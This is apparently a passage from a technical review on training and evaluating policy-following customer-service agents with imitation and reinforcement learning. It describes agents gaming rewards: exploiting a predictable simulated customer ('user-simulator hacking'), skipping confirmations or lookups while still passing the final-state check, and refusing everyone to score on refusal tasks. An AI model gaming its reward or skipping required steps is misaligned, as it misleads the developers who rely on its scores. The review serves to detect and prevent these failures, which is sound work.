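| Verify the customer's identity before a change | no | yes | only if the reference treats it as a dependency | yes, with errors |
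| Get a "yes" before each change | no | yes, with a label from the simulated customer | no | yes, with errors |
| Never write to the customer and call a tool in one message | no | yes | no | yes, but a program is cheaper |
| Describe rules, prices and times correctly | no | only values in a fixed format | no | yes, with errors |

For reinforcement learning, a sensible reward therefore starts with the state check, subtracts a penalty for each violation that a program can detect, and gives credit for required steps such as confirmations. The penalties should reflect the harm, so that writing a message alongside a tool call carries a much smaller penalty than charging a card without permission. Judges can filter out imitation data that contains false statements and monitor for such statements during training.

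People can check every clause of the policy, but they only have time to review a sample of trajectories. The experts in the audit spent about 10.8 minutes on each attempt. At that rate, reviewing 512,000 rollouts would take more than 92,000 hours, while reviewing 200 would take 36. The sample should include trajectories that passed every automatic check, which Cao and colleagues left out of their full review. If people find no violations in 200 such trajectories chosen at random, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. If they find several violations of the same kind, the developer knows which rule to add to the reward.

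## Training the agent and simulating the user

Once the tasks, environment and reward are in place, developers usually collect teacher trajectories that pass the state check, use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then run reinforcement learning in the same environments. The result also depends on the simulated customer, because its mistakes can make the agent lose its reward for correct work.

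### LOGIGEN's two routes

Zeng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode as the teacher and the ordinary version of the same model as the customer. They then trained Qwen3 models of two sizes by two routes. On the first route, a model imitated all 20,000 verified trajectories, going through the set twice, and had no reinforcement learning. On the second, it imitated only about 3,000 (a short first stage known as a cold start) and then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The training program ignored the customer's messages and the tool results when it updated the model, so the model learned only from its own text. These are the success rates on τ²-bench:

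| Model and training | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 38.6% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 30.8% |
| 8B, 3,000 trajectories | 59.1% | 44.0% | 59.1% | 53.5% |
| 8B, 3,000 trajectories, then reinforcement learning | 79.5% | 54.7% | 81.3% | 71.8% |
| 8B, 20,000 trajectories only | 74.1% | 61.5% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| 32B, untrained | 53.3% | 42.0% | 26.9% | 40.7% |
| 32B, 3,000 trajectories | 65.3% | 50.8% | 71.9% | 62.7% |
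| 32B, 3,000 trajectories, then reinforcement learning | 85.1% | 64.7% | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| 32B, 20,000 trajectories only | 82.0% | 64.0% | 86.6% | 77.5% |

(The three domain scores in the second row average 54.1%, so one of the published figures is slightly off.)

For the 32-billion-parameter model, imitating the first 3,000 trajectories added 22 points, and reinforcement learning added almost 17 more. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement-learning stage is necessary, but imitating another 17,000 trajectories instead added almost 15 points. The two-point difference is about the size of its standard error, even if every attempt is independent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed about equally well overall. Reinforcement learning scored 5.4 points higher in retail and 6.8 points lower in the airline domain.

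Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the verified data. Both routes used the same kind of tasks, databases and state checks, and both produced a better agent. Imitation used 17,000 extra transcripts from a strong teacher, while the other route used 512,000 practice conversations. A developer who has a strong teacher should probably try imitation first, since it costs less and is easier to run.

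Imitation is limited by the quality of the teacher, though. The teacher scored 81.1% in retail, 63.8% in airline and 96.2% in telecom, so the larger model had caught up with it in two domains through imitation alone. With reinforcement learning, the larger model scored four points above the teacher in retail. In the banking domain, where the best agents fail about half the tasks, a teacher would produce fewer correct transcripts, and mostly for the easier tasks, so reinforcement learning should matter more there.

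Zeng and colleagues do not report two experiments that would make the comparison clearer. One is running reinforcement learning on the model that had already imitated 20,000 trajectories, which would show whether the two gains add up. The other is training a model on the teacher's unfiltered trajectories, which would measure what the state check contributes.

The agent was also unreliable after imitation training. The larger model succeeded in about 82% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 56.1% of the tasks.

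### Starting reinforcement learning too early

Without a cold start, a weak model may succeed too rarely to learn. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tasks published by Gao and colleagues. Ordinary GRPO raised its retail score from 45.6% to 67.5% and its airline score from 31.0% to 46.5%, but its telecom score stayed at 36.8%.

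Much of the trouble in telecom came from the model repeatedly trying, early in the task, to operate the customer's phone itself, which made every later step fail too. When all the rollouts of a task failed, the team gave the model the correct answer and had it find and rewrite the step that had gone wrong. A check rejected any rewritten step that revealed the answer. With one corrected rollout added to each failed group, the telecom score rose to 61.4%. Without the check for leaked answers, it reached only 38.6%.

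A newer model may not need this help. Qwen3.5-9B solved 92.1% of the telecom tasks before any of this training, and ordinary GRPO added only 3.5 points. In the airline domain, where the model started at 60.5%, GRPO added 14.5 points. A developer should measure how often the model already succeeds in each domain before choosing a training method.

The large gains in LOGIGEN were greatest on telecom, even though its simulated customers can only talk and have no phone to operate. The models may have learned a general habit of working through a problem with the customer, so some of the gain may have little to do with obeying a business policy.

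### Credit for individual turns

Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage. If the agent enters the wrong approval status for a flight, gets an error, corrects the entry and finishes the task, training reinforces the wrong entry along with everything else.

Zeng and colleagues change this with what they call turn-aware GRPO. If Aᵢ is the ordinary advantage of rollout i and rₜ is the step reward for turn t (the change in progress towards the target state, or a fixed penalty for a rejected call), the advantage of that turn is

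Aᵢₜ = Aᵢ + min(rₜ, 0)

A harmful step lowers the advantage, but a helpful step doesn't raise it. A step can make progress without being the best choice, and the team feared that a bonus would leave the model stuck on mediocre solutions.

Suppose the penalty for a rejected call is 0.5 and six of eight rollouts succeed. Each successful rollout has an advantage of +0.58, so a rejected call within it gets only +0.08 and training barely reinforces it. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and a rejected call within it still gets +2.15. The penalty therefore has the least effect on hard tasks, where successful rollouts are rare and each one has a large influence on training.

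If all eight rollouts succeed, the ordinary advantage is zero, but a rejected call still gets −0.5, so the model can still learn from the group. A developer who also filters out groups with identical outcomes should therefore keep these. Groups where every rollout fails need more care, because the penalty is the only signal and the agent could avoid it by making no calls.

The 8-billion-parameter model learned faster with the turn-level penalty than with ordinary GRPO and ended with a higher training reward. The larger model gained much less. Both models also scored higher on τ²-bench with the penalty. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a larger model can identify which steps caused a failure without the penalty. There is only one training curve for each method and model size, so the larger model's small gain could be due to chance.

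*WEFT* (2026), a paper on training general tool-using agents, also supports the general idea. It compared training with advantages for whole trajectories against training with advantages for single turns, using the same fine-tuned starting model, tasks and reward checks. Turn-level training scored higher on all three benchmarks, including τ²-bench, at both model sizes.

But adding a small reward for every useful step can backfire. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which a lookup earns 0.3. The lookup's own advantage is slightly positive, but in a failed rollout the much larger negative advantage from the outcome outweighs it, so training discourages the lookup. An agent trained this way may stop checking the fare before it changes a flight. LOGIGEN's method doesn't solve this problem, because it gives a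 lookup a step reward of zero and the lookup takes on the advantage of the whole rollout.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) divides a rollout at the customer's messages and gives each part additional credit based on how the customer reacts next. This could reward a useful question even if the conversation later fails. However, it also makes the agent's training more dependent on the simulated customer, whose reactions may be wrong.

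### AReaL-SEA's recipe

Gao and colleagues followed the same general order, but before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned both the agent and the model that plays the customer. They then trained a separate agent for each domain with ordinary GRPO. During tests, GPT-4.1 played the customer.

| Model and training | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, untrained | 56.0% | 54.2% | 28.5% |
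| 30B, SFT | 60.0% | 69.1% | 85.4% |
| 30B, SFT and reinforcement learning | 70.5% | 75.0% | 95.6% |
| 235B, untrained | 58.0% | 59.9% | 53.7% |
| 235B, SFT | 64.0% | 71.5% | 87.9% |
| 235B, SFT and reinforcement learning | 73.0% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

Imitation again produced most of the gain in retail and telecom. In the airline domain, reinforcement learning contributed more, adding 10.5 of the 14.5 points the smaller model gained. Unlike in LOGIGEN's second route, reinforcement learning here began from a model that had already imitated the full set for its domain, so the results show that it can still help after full imitation.

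It also made the smaller model more reliable. The share of airline tasks it solved in all four attempts rose from 38% to 52%, and the telecom share from 70.8% to 86.0%. In retail, the gain was only 3.5 points. The larger model's reliability figures need more caution, because its published airline pass^3 after imitation (58.0%) is higher than its pass^2 (56.3%). This is impossible, since an agent that succeeds three times out of three has also succeeded twice.

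Using more rollouts per training step improved results on the airline tasks. Runs with 256 rollouts per step ended at 64.0% and 66.0%, while runs with 512 ended at about 70%. Pass^4 rose from 40% to between 52% and 54%. A larger batch averages out more of the luck in any one conversation.

Dropping groups with identical outcomes raised the airline score from 65.0% to 70.5%, and pass^4 from 40% to 52%. Gao and colleagues write that such groups add noise. But the advantages in these groups are all zero, so they more likely reduce the effective batch size. If half the groups have identical outcomes, only half of the 512 rollouts contribute to learning. With 200 test attempts per setting, the 5.5-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. The pass^4 result, 26 tasks against 20, also favors the filter. Since the filter is simple to add, it is worth using despite the limited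 evidence.

A company may prefer one agent for all its work to a separate one for each domain. For the 235-billion-parameter model, imitation training worked as well on all three domains together (74.7% on average) as on each alone (74.5%). After reinforcement learning, the single agent averaged 81.3%, compared with 82.1% for the three specialists. The 30-billion-parameter model did better with separate data, averaging 71.5% after imitation, compared with 63.7% with mixed data. Mixing the data also lowered its telecom score by 15 points. A small model may have trouble holding several sets of rules and procedures at once, although LOGIGEN's 8-billion-parameter model did well after training on eight fields.

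### How a customer's mistake becomes the agent's penalty

Suppose a simulated customer's phone has no signal, and the agent correctly asks the customer to switch off airplane mode. The customer instead changes several unrelated settings until the conversation runs out of turns. The phone still has no signal, so the rollout gets a reward of 0. Training then makes the agent's choices in that rollout less likely, including the correct instruction. It doesn't update the customer model, which made the mistake.

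Gao and colleagues show two such conversations, in which the simulated customers have the same private instructions. The untuned customer model ignores the agent's request and uses irrelevant tools, while the tuned one carries out the request and the task succeeds.

They then measured how the simulated customer affected training. The 30-billion-parameter agent solved 85.4% of telecom attempts after imitation. Reinforcement learning lowered its score to 75.6% when an untuned copy of the same Qwen model played the customer, and raised it to 95.6% when the copy had been fine-tuned on AReaL-SEA's synthetic dialogues. GPT-4.1 played the customer in both final tests, so the 20-point difference reflects what the agents had learned. The experiment covers only telecom, where customers use tools, and the effect may be smaller in domains where they only talk.

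Random mistakes alone probably don't explain so large a fall. If the agent handles all eight conversations correctly and the customer spoils two, the advantages of the six successes and two failures add up to zero, so mistakes unrelated to the agent's behavior mostly make training noisier. For the agent to get ten points worse, its behavior must have influenced how often the customer failed. Perhaps certain kinds of instruction confused the untuned customer, and the agent learned to avoid them even though GPT-4.1 would have followed them. Gao and colleagues did not test this.

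The simulated customer's mistakes, like a judge's false flags, matter more as the agent improves, and filtering out groups with identical outcomes doesn't remove them. If the customer spoils 10% of conversations on a task the agent has mastered, 57% of groups of eight conversations will have mixed outcomes and pass the filter.

### Customers who say too much or too little

A simulated customer can also make a task too easy. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven customer models. In retail alone, it ranged from 58.8% with GPT-5.4-mini to 88.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

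A judge model then checked whether each customer had followed its private instructions, and found a violation in 24.4% of the successful attempts. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. One telecom customer opened the conversation by stating a name and phone number, so the agent didn't need to ask for them. In another successful attempt, a customer described switching off airplane mode without calling the function that does it.

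The reward changes little when customers disclose information too soon. Jain and Sandhu found that early disclosure lowered success by only about four points, compared with about 52 when customers strayed from their goal. In successful conversations, agents made about one fewer tool call and asked about 0.25 fewer questions on average when customers disclosed too much. An agent in training would therefore earn full reward with less practice at gathering information. If customers usually volunteer their identity, for example, the agent may never learn to ask for it.

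This last step is a prediction, since Jain and Sandhu did not train any agents. Their judge also misses some errors. The customer skipped a required action in 54 telecom conversations, and the judge flagged no errors in 23 of them. A program can catch these cases by checking the log of the customer's tool calls.

Real customers often say too little. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by replacing random sentences in a simulated customer's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated customer got no sign that anything was missing. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with complete replies succeeded in 53.9% of attempts at τ²-bench's retail tasks, but only 41.2% when 40% of the sentences were hidden.

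Training with the incomplete replies did not fix this. An agent trained with 40% of the sentences hidden scored 39.2% under the same conditions and 47.1% with complete replies. Mixing different levels of hidden text or increasing the level gradually gave no clear benefit. On ToolWOZ, another benchmark of booking tasks, an agent told that replies might be incomplete asked for missing information five times as often, but its success rate hardly changed because it didn't know which missing detail mattered.

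Bao and colleagues got better results by changing how training assigns credit. Before each action, the agent writes a short hidden note on what the task needs, what is still missing and what its recent tool calls returned. A program uses the notes to find turns in different rollouts where the agent was in a similar position, and compares how those rollouts ended. For a turn t in rollout i, the extra advantage is

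(Gᵢₜ − Ḡ) / σ

where Gᵢₜ is the rollout's final reward, discounted by how many turns remain, Ḡ is the average for the similar turns and σ is the spread of rewards for the whole task. The program limits extreme values and adds the result to the ordinary advantage. A success from a position where most rollouts fail therefore earns more than a success from an easy one.

On ToolWOZ with 40% of the sentences hidden, this method raised a 2-billion-parameter agent's score to 76.8%. Ordinary GRPO reached 62.5% when it started from the same fine-tuned model and 72.0% when it started from the original model. Writing the notes without using them for comparison didn't help. On τ²-bench, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 42.7%, only one point above the best alternative, so it is unclear how much the method helps with long policies.

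Bao and colleagues also observed agents acting without confirmation after training, the kind of violation that a final-state reward cannot detect.

### An agent that learns its simulator

Even a simulated customer that makes few mistakes can train the agent badly if it is too predictable. The agent may learn to use phrases that get extra hints or easy agreement from the particular model playing the customer, instead of learning to do the job. Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking.

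They tested it by training Qwen-32B on part of their data, without a cold start, against two versions of the same simulated customer. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the replies for both, one at a temperature of 0.1 and the other at 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, so the customer tends to phrase the same reply the same way each time at 0.1, while its wording varies much more at 1.0.

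The agent trained with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher training rewards than the agent trained at a temperature of 1.0. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer on τ²-bench, the first agent's retail score peaked after about 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply. The second agent's scores held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the first agent's score stayed high throughout.

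The higher training reward does not prove that the first agent was exploiting anything, because a simulated customer with less random wording may also make fewer mistakes. The later decline with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence of exploitation, especially since the scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 did not fall. Zeng and colleagues give no example of a phrase that the agent exploited, so exactly what it exploited is unknown.

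LOGIGEN trained its main models with the more varied simulated customer and used the same customer model in the final tests, so the 79.5% score doesn't show whether the trained models depend on that customer model's particular behavior.

The size of the customer model does not reliably predict how useful it is for training. In a preliminary study, Bao and colleagues trained agents with either a 20-billion- or a 120-billion-parameter customer model. After four passes through the tasks, each agent did better with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed, so a comparison at a single point in training could have supported either conclusion.

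### Warning signs and remedies

Several of these problems are invisible in the training reward, so a developer has to look for them separately.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while the score with a different customer model falls | The agent has adapted to one simulator | Go back to the version that scored best with the other model, and vary the customers |
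| Success falls soon after reinforcement learning begins | The customer is failing to follow correct instructions | Read failed rollouts, then tune or replace the customer model |
| Reward stays level while the agent asks fewer questions or makes fewer lookups | Customers volunteer information, or the agent is skipping checks | Correct the customers and add rule checks to the reward |
| The customer reports an action that is missing from the tool log | The customer is inventing results | Exclude those rollouts and repair the customer |

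The easiest precaution is to test the customer model before training. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark based on the τ-bench design, offers a practical method. It measured how many conversations contained any customer error and how many contained an error that changed the result. It tested each candidate with three agents, including a small one, because a weak agent can lead a customer into situations that a strong one avoids. GLM-5.2 had the lowest error rates with all three agents and showed no sign of doing better when the agent was also GLM-5.2.

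A cheaper model can simulate the customer almost as faithfully as a more expensive one. In Jain and Sandhu's comparison, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model followed all its instructions in 84.5% of conversations, at about $0.0175 per conversation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 86.4%, at more than three times the cost. Simulating the customer for 1,000 tasks with 64 rollouts each would cost about $1,100 with Gemma and $3,600 with Gemini.

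When the simulated customer does make an error, the developer can remove the rollout before calculating the group's average reward. This must be done whether the agent succeeded or failed, because removing only the failures would make the agent appear more successful than it is. None of these studies tested this remedy, which depends on detecting customer errors accurately.

Zeng and colleagues recommend using several models as customers, a wider range of personalities and occasional interruptions, so that the agent doesn't adapt to one simulator. They tested only the change in temperature. A developer who uses several customers should keep at least one model out of training and test the agent against it every hundred steps or so. In LOGIGEN's experiment, such a test would have shown the decline hundreds of steps before the end of the run, while the training reward still looked good.

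A simulated customer that follows its script can still behave unlike a real person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent and reward, to measure how their behavior differed from a simulator's. A company can do the same on a small scale by having its own service staff play difficult customers before the agent serves real ones.

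## Judging whether the agent learned to follow policies

An agent that scores higher on τ²-bench's airline tasks after training may have learned to read a policy and apply it to a new customer, or it may have learned that airlines don't change the cheapest tickets, which is true of the benchmark's airline but not of every airline. The agent can pass the state check either way. To find out which it learned, a developer has to test it under conditions absent from the training data, with enough tasks to rule out luck.

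### Four degrees of separation

| What is new in the test | What a higher score can show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | The agent can handle these tasks, perhaps from memory | *Trajectory2Gym* on τ-bench's airline tasks |
| The customers and requests, but not the policy | The agent can apply this policy | AReaL-SEA on τ²-bench |
| The policy, tools and database, in a familiar industry | The agent can work from new rules | LOGIGEN on τ²-bench |
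| The industry as well | The agent doesn't depend on knowing the business | none of the three |

*Trajectory2Gym* labels its τ-bench airline result as a seen-task result. For its three largest models, training raised scores on these airline tasks by 30 to 32 points and on τ-bench's retail tasks by only 15 to 20. Memorization could explain part of the difference, but the airline scores also started lower and had more room to rise. At the two smaller sizes, the airline gains were no larger than the retail gains. The τ²-bench results are closer to the second degree because τ²-bench has separate test tasks. However, it revised the original airline tasks instead of replacing them, so some of its 20 airline test tasks may match ones used in training unless the team removed them.

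Gao and colleagues generated new tasks for AReaL-SEA in the same three domains as the test. This much separation between training and test is right for a company that wants an agent for its own service, since the agent will serve new customers under a policy it was trained on.

Each LOGIGEN environment has its own generated policy, but the industries are familiar. Zeng and colleagues list order support, after-sales support, travel booking and telecom troubleshooting among the training scenarios. A new policy can also contain familiar clauses. For example, LOGIGEN's published travel policy requires the agent to summarize each change and get a "yes" before making it, as τ²-bench's policies do.

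The dataset covers eight fields, so a developer could run a stricter test with little extra work by training on seven, testing on the eighth, and repeating this for each field. Zeng and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

### Training apart from the test

Some teams build environments without a particular benchmark in mind. In *AGENTMERCURY*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) start with a description of a business, generate its software services, database and rules, and then write tasks. They made 4,783 environments in 14 industries and used 43,300 tasks for reinforcement learning. Some rules appear in documents the agent has to find. The environment does not enforce the rules that link one service to another. For instance, an event in one service may require the agent to create a record in another, and at the end a program checks whether the record exists.

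The main test was EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office work such as email, calendars, human resources and IT support. The table also includes a mathematics competition (AIME 2026) and a set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench). It gives scores before and after training with GRPO, each averaged over three runs.

| Test | 4B, before | 4B, after | 35B, before | 35B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
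| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 12.3 | 15.7 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| τ³-bench airline | 48.8 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
| τ³-bench retail | 70.4 | 73.6 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| τ³-bench telecom | 92.5 | 91.9 | 49.1 | 68.9 |
| AIME 2026 | 45.9 | 56.0 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.6 | 44.0 | 74.3 | 79.0 |

The gains on EnterpriseOps-Gym are small but broad. The smaller model improved in seven of eight kinds of work and the larger one in all eight. But the smaller model's largest gain in the table was in mathematics, where there is no company policy to follow, so it must have learned something general. It may have learned to finish its answers, because Jeong and Yoon found that far fewer responses ran into the length limit as training went on. Finishing more answers would help in mathematics as well as in tasks governed by policy, such as refunds.

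The larger model's τ³-bench gains are hard to interpret. Before training, its telecom score averaged 49.1% across three runs with a standard deviation of 49.8 points, which is possible only if the runs scored close to 0%, 48% and 100%. An agent's skill doesn't vary that much between runs of the same tasks, so a technical fault, such as badly formatted tool calls, probably ruined some runs. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model also beat the untrained larger one in all three domains. Jeong and Yoon interpret the smaller spread in scores after training as greater consistency, but the training may just have fixed the fault.

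*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, which has 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks for everyday services such as shopping and travel. The pipeline writes the tasks first, then builds a database and tools that make them possible. No stage writes a company policy, and the pipeline assumes that the customer has already logged in, so the agent never practises checking an identity. A judge model decides whether the agent succeeded, using a program's comparison of the database before and after the agent's attempt. Wang and colleagues report that agents trained only in these environments generalized well to three tool-use benchmarks.

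CodeGym's tasks are even further from customer service. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns pieces of solutions to programming problems into tools, which the agent has to call in a suitable order. Training in CodeGym raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's τ-bench score by 8.7 points.

### Policies or general tool use?

The CodeGym result shows that an agent can gain almost nine points on τ-bench without practising on any company's rules, so a gain of that size from policy data is weak evidence that an agent has learned to follow policies. LOGIGEN's larger model gained 38.8 points on τ²-bench, which is much harder to attribute to general practice with tools. Still, subtracting one gain from the other would not isolate the effect of policy data, because the two results used different starting models and benchmark versions.

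General skill with tools is not enough to do well on τ²-bench. *Trajectory2Gym* compared an 8-billion-parameter model from *EnvFactory* with its own model of the same size. On BFCL, the *EnvFactory* model scored 77.6% and the *Trajectory2Gym* model 78.6%, but on τ²-bench they scored 26.7% and 74.2%. The *Trajectory2Gym* model had also trained on the kinds of business that τ²-bench covers, so the gap could reflect knowledge of those domains as much as an ability to follow rules.

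A developer could test whether an agent follows the written policy or relies on how airlines usually behave by editing one rule and leaving the customer, the request and the starting database unchanged. For example, the policy could forbid changes to the cheapest fare in one version and allow them for $50 in the other. An agent that follows the policy will refuse the change in the first version and offer it in the second, while an agent that relies on usual airline behavior will refuse in both. The developer should count a pair as passed only if the agent handles both versions correctly. None of these teams reports such a test.

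The opposite test is to change things that shouldn't matter. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by rephrasing instructions, reordering the fields in tool results or renaming a tool's parameters, then dividing the new success rate by the original one. If renaming parameters cuts an agent's success rate from 80% to 60%, its robustness is 0.75. If a trained agent's success rate falls much more than the untrained model's, the agent has probably learned the benchmark's particular tools.

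### How much of a score is luck

With M tasks and one run, a score of p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / M)

For 50 airline tasks and a 65% success rate, this is 6.7 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 2,275 tasks.

Running the same tasks again helps less than one might expect. Let V be the variance in the agent's true success rate from task to task, and let W be the average variance of a single attempt at the same task. Li and colleagues, the ThinkingBox team, give the variance of a score after N runs in a form equivalent to

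(V + W/N) / M

Repetition shrinks only W. The following standard errors are for two invented sets of 50 tasks, both with an average success rate of 65%.

| The agent's success on the tasks | 1 run | 4 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% on every task | 6.7 points | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Always on 30, never on 15, half the time on 5 | 6.7 points | 6.5 points | 6.4 points |

Real agents are often closer to the second case. On ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, Claude Opus 5's score has a standard error of 1.9 points after 20 runs, and it would have been about 2.1 after a single run.

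LOGIGEN's larger model scored 64.0% on the airline tasks after imitating the full set of trajectories and 64.7% after reinforcement learning. The difference is about one success in 150 attempts. (A score of 64.7% fits 97 successes in 150 attempts, or three runs of the tasks, although Zeng and colleagues describe their scores as averages of four.)

Comparing two models on the same 50 tasks is more precise than comparing them on different ones, because both face the same easy and hard tasks, but results still vary by chance. If these models vary from run to run as much as the three in Cao's policy audit, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so a change of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. The smaller model's airline score was 6.8 points lower with reinforcement learning than with full imitation, which is about twice the standard error and may be a real loss.

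Running more tasks under one policy is also not enough to show how the agent would handle a new policy. LOGIGEN's larger model scored 85.1%, 64.7% and 88.6% in three domains, a standard deviation of about 13 points. If we treat the domains as a random sample of policies, their average has a standard error of about 7.5 points. With 200 test tasks, the standard error would be roughly 4 points if they were split evenly across 20 policies, and about 13 if they all used one policy. Three domains are too few to estimate the spread well, but testing more policies would clearly reduce the error.

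### Tables with different customers

Zeng and colleagues describe LOGIGEN's score of 79.5% as competitive with GPT-5's 80.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in LOGIGEN's test, while GPT-4.1 did so in GPT-5's. Of the 32 models in their main table, eleven were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer, eight with DeepSeek-V3.2, two with GPT-4o and one with Gemini 3 Pro. The table doesn't list a customer model for the other ten.

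Jain and Sandhu found that changing only the model playing the customer moved one agent's average success by 15 points, so a half-point gap between rows with different customer models is too small to show which agent is better. The eight rows with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer support firmer conclusions, because they include LOGIGEN's starting models and its teacher.

The same customer model can behave differently with different agents. ThinkingBox used two judge models to look for customer messages with unsupported or contradictory claims that could affect the task. The judges flagged 6.3% of messages overall, but 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2 and only 0.4% with Qwen3.6-27B. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked, so the true rates are probably lower. Even so, the agent's questions seem to influence how often the customer invents something. Developers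 should therefore report customer errors separately for each agent.

### When one success is not enough

After imitation training, LOGIGEN's larger model solved 64 of the 114 retail tasks in all four attempts, a pass^4 of 56.1%. Its 84 failed attempts were spread over the other 50 tasks. If every task had been equally hard, its single-attempt success rate of 81.6% would have given a pass^4 of only 44%.

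Li and colleagues ran models 20 times on each ThinkingBox task, which makes the differences between the models much clearer. The tasks cover retail, hotels, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm.

| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once, of 507 | Tasks solved all 20 times, of 507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
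| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

(The published pass^20 figures are higher for most models because the formula gives partial credit. A task solved 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.)

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look equally good on single attempts, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt for more than three times as many tasks. A company could give such an agent the kinds of request it handles reliably and send the rest to staff. That is harder with Kimi-K3, which solved 408 of the 507 tasks on some attempts but not others. Those 408 tasks would be useful for training Kimi-K3 further with GRPO, though, because mixed outcomes provide a training signal.

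### Harder tests

Success in one ThinkingBox industry is also a poor predictor of success in another. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of its retail attempts and 8.3% of its car insurance attempts. The 14 models in the main results without ThinkingBox training had their highest average in retail (58.8%) and their lowest in car insurance (33.2%). Li and colleagues suggest that models know ordinary shopping procedures better. The retail policy is also the shortest, at 945 words, while the others run from 1,747 to 3,684, so its rules may be easier to apply.

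Qwen3.8-27B gained nine points after reinforcement learning on ThinkingBox, and it improved in all five domains. It trained on 187 tasks, none of which were in the test. Li and colleagues do not say that the test companies were also new, so the safest reading is that the model succeeded on new tasks under familiar policies.

In τ³-bench's banking domain, the agent has to find the policy before it can follow it, and the best models still fail about half the tasks. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) used this domain in *Learning on the Job* to test agents that keep notes between attempts while their weights stay fixed. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of attempts without notes. In one condition with notes, the agent saw the verified sequence of actions after each failure, wrote down a rule, and could look up that rule when it attempted the same task again. It averaged 39.7% success over four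 attempts.

The notes were empty on the first attempt. If that attempt went about as well as without notes, the later three averaged about 45%. In that case, the agent failed more than half the time on tasks it had already attempted, even though it had seen the correct actions after each failure. Retrying the same tasks is the lowest degree of separation, and even there an agent can have the answer and still not use it correctly.

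The notes also helped a model that hadn't written them. Mistral Large gained 22.4 points from reading Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet gained 6.6 from Mistral's. But Tablan and colleagues tested the notes on the same tasks used to produce them, so the results show that knowledge can pass between models but don't show that it carries over to new customers or policies.

LOGIGEN, AReaL-SEA and *Trajectory2Gym* do not report scores on the banking domain. It would be a demanding test for all three, as long as nobody generates training tasks from its documents first.

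### A short protocol

1. Hold out whole policies before generating any data. Include at least 20 if possible, some from industries that the training set leaves out entirely. For some tasks, write a second version with one rule changed so that the correct result changes too.
2. Test the agent before and after training on the same tasks, with at least three customer models. Keep one of them out of training, report the results for each separately, and check the customers' errors.
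3. Run each task at least four times and report pass^1 and pass^4. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole policies with all their tasks and runs, since treating every attempt as independent makes the result look too certain.
4. Audit the procedure as well as the final state, because many successful attempts break a rule on the way. Rabanser and colleagues suggest weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for violations of low, medium and high severity. They report safety separately from the overall reliability score, since an average can hide a rare but serious violation. A developer should do the same, and have people read a sample of the attempts that passed.
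5. Pair each request that the agent must refuse with a similar one that it must carry out, and report the two success rates separately, because an overall score of 50% could come from an agent that refuses everyone.
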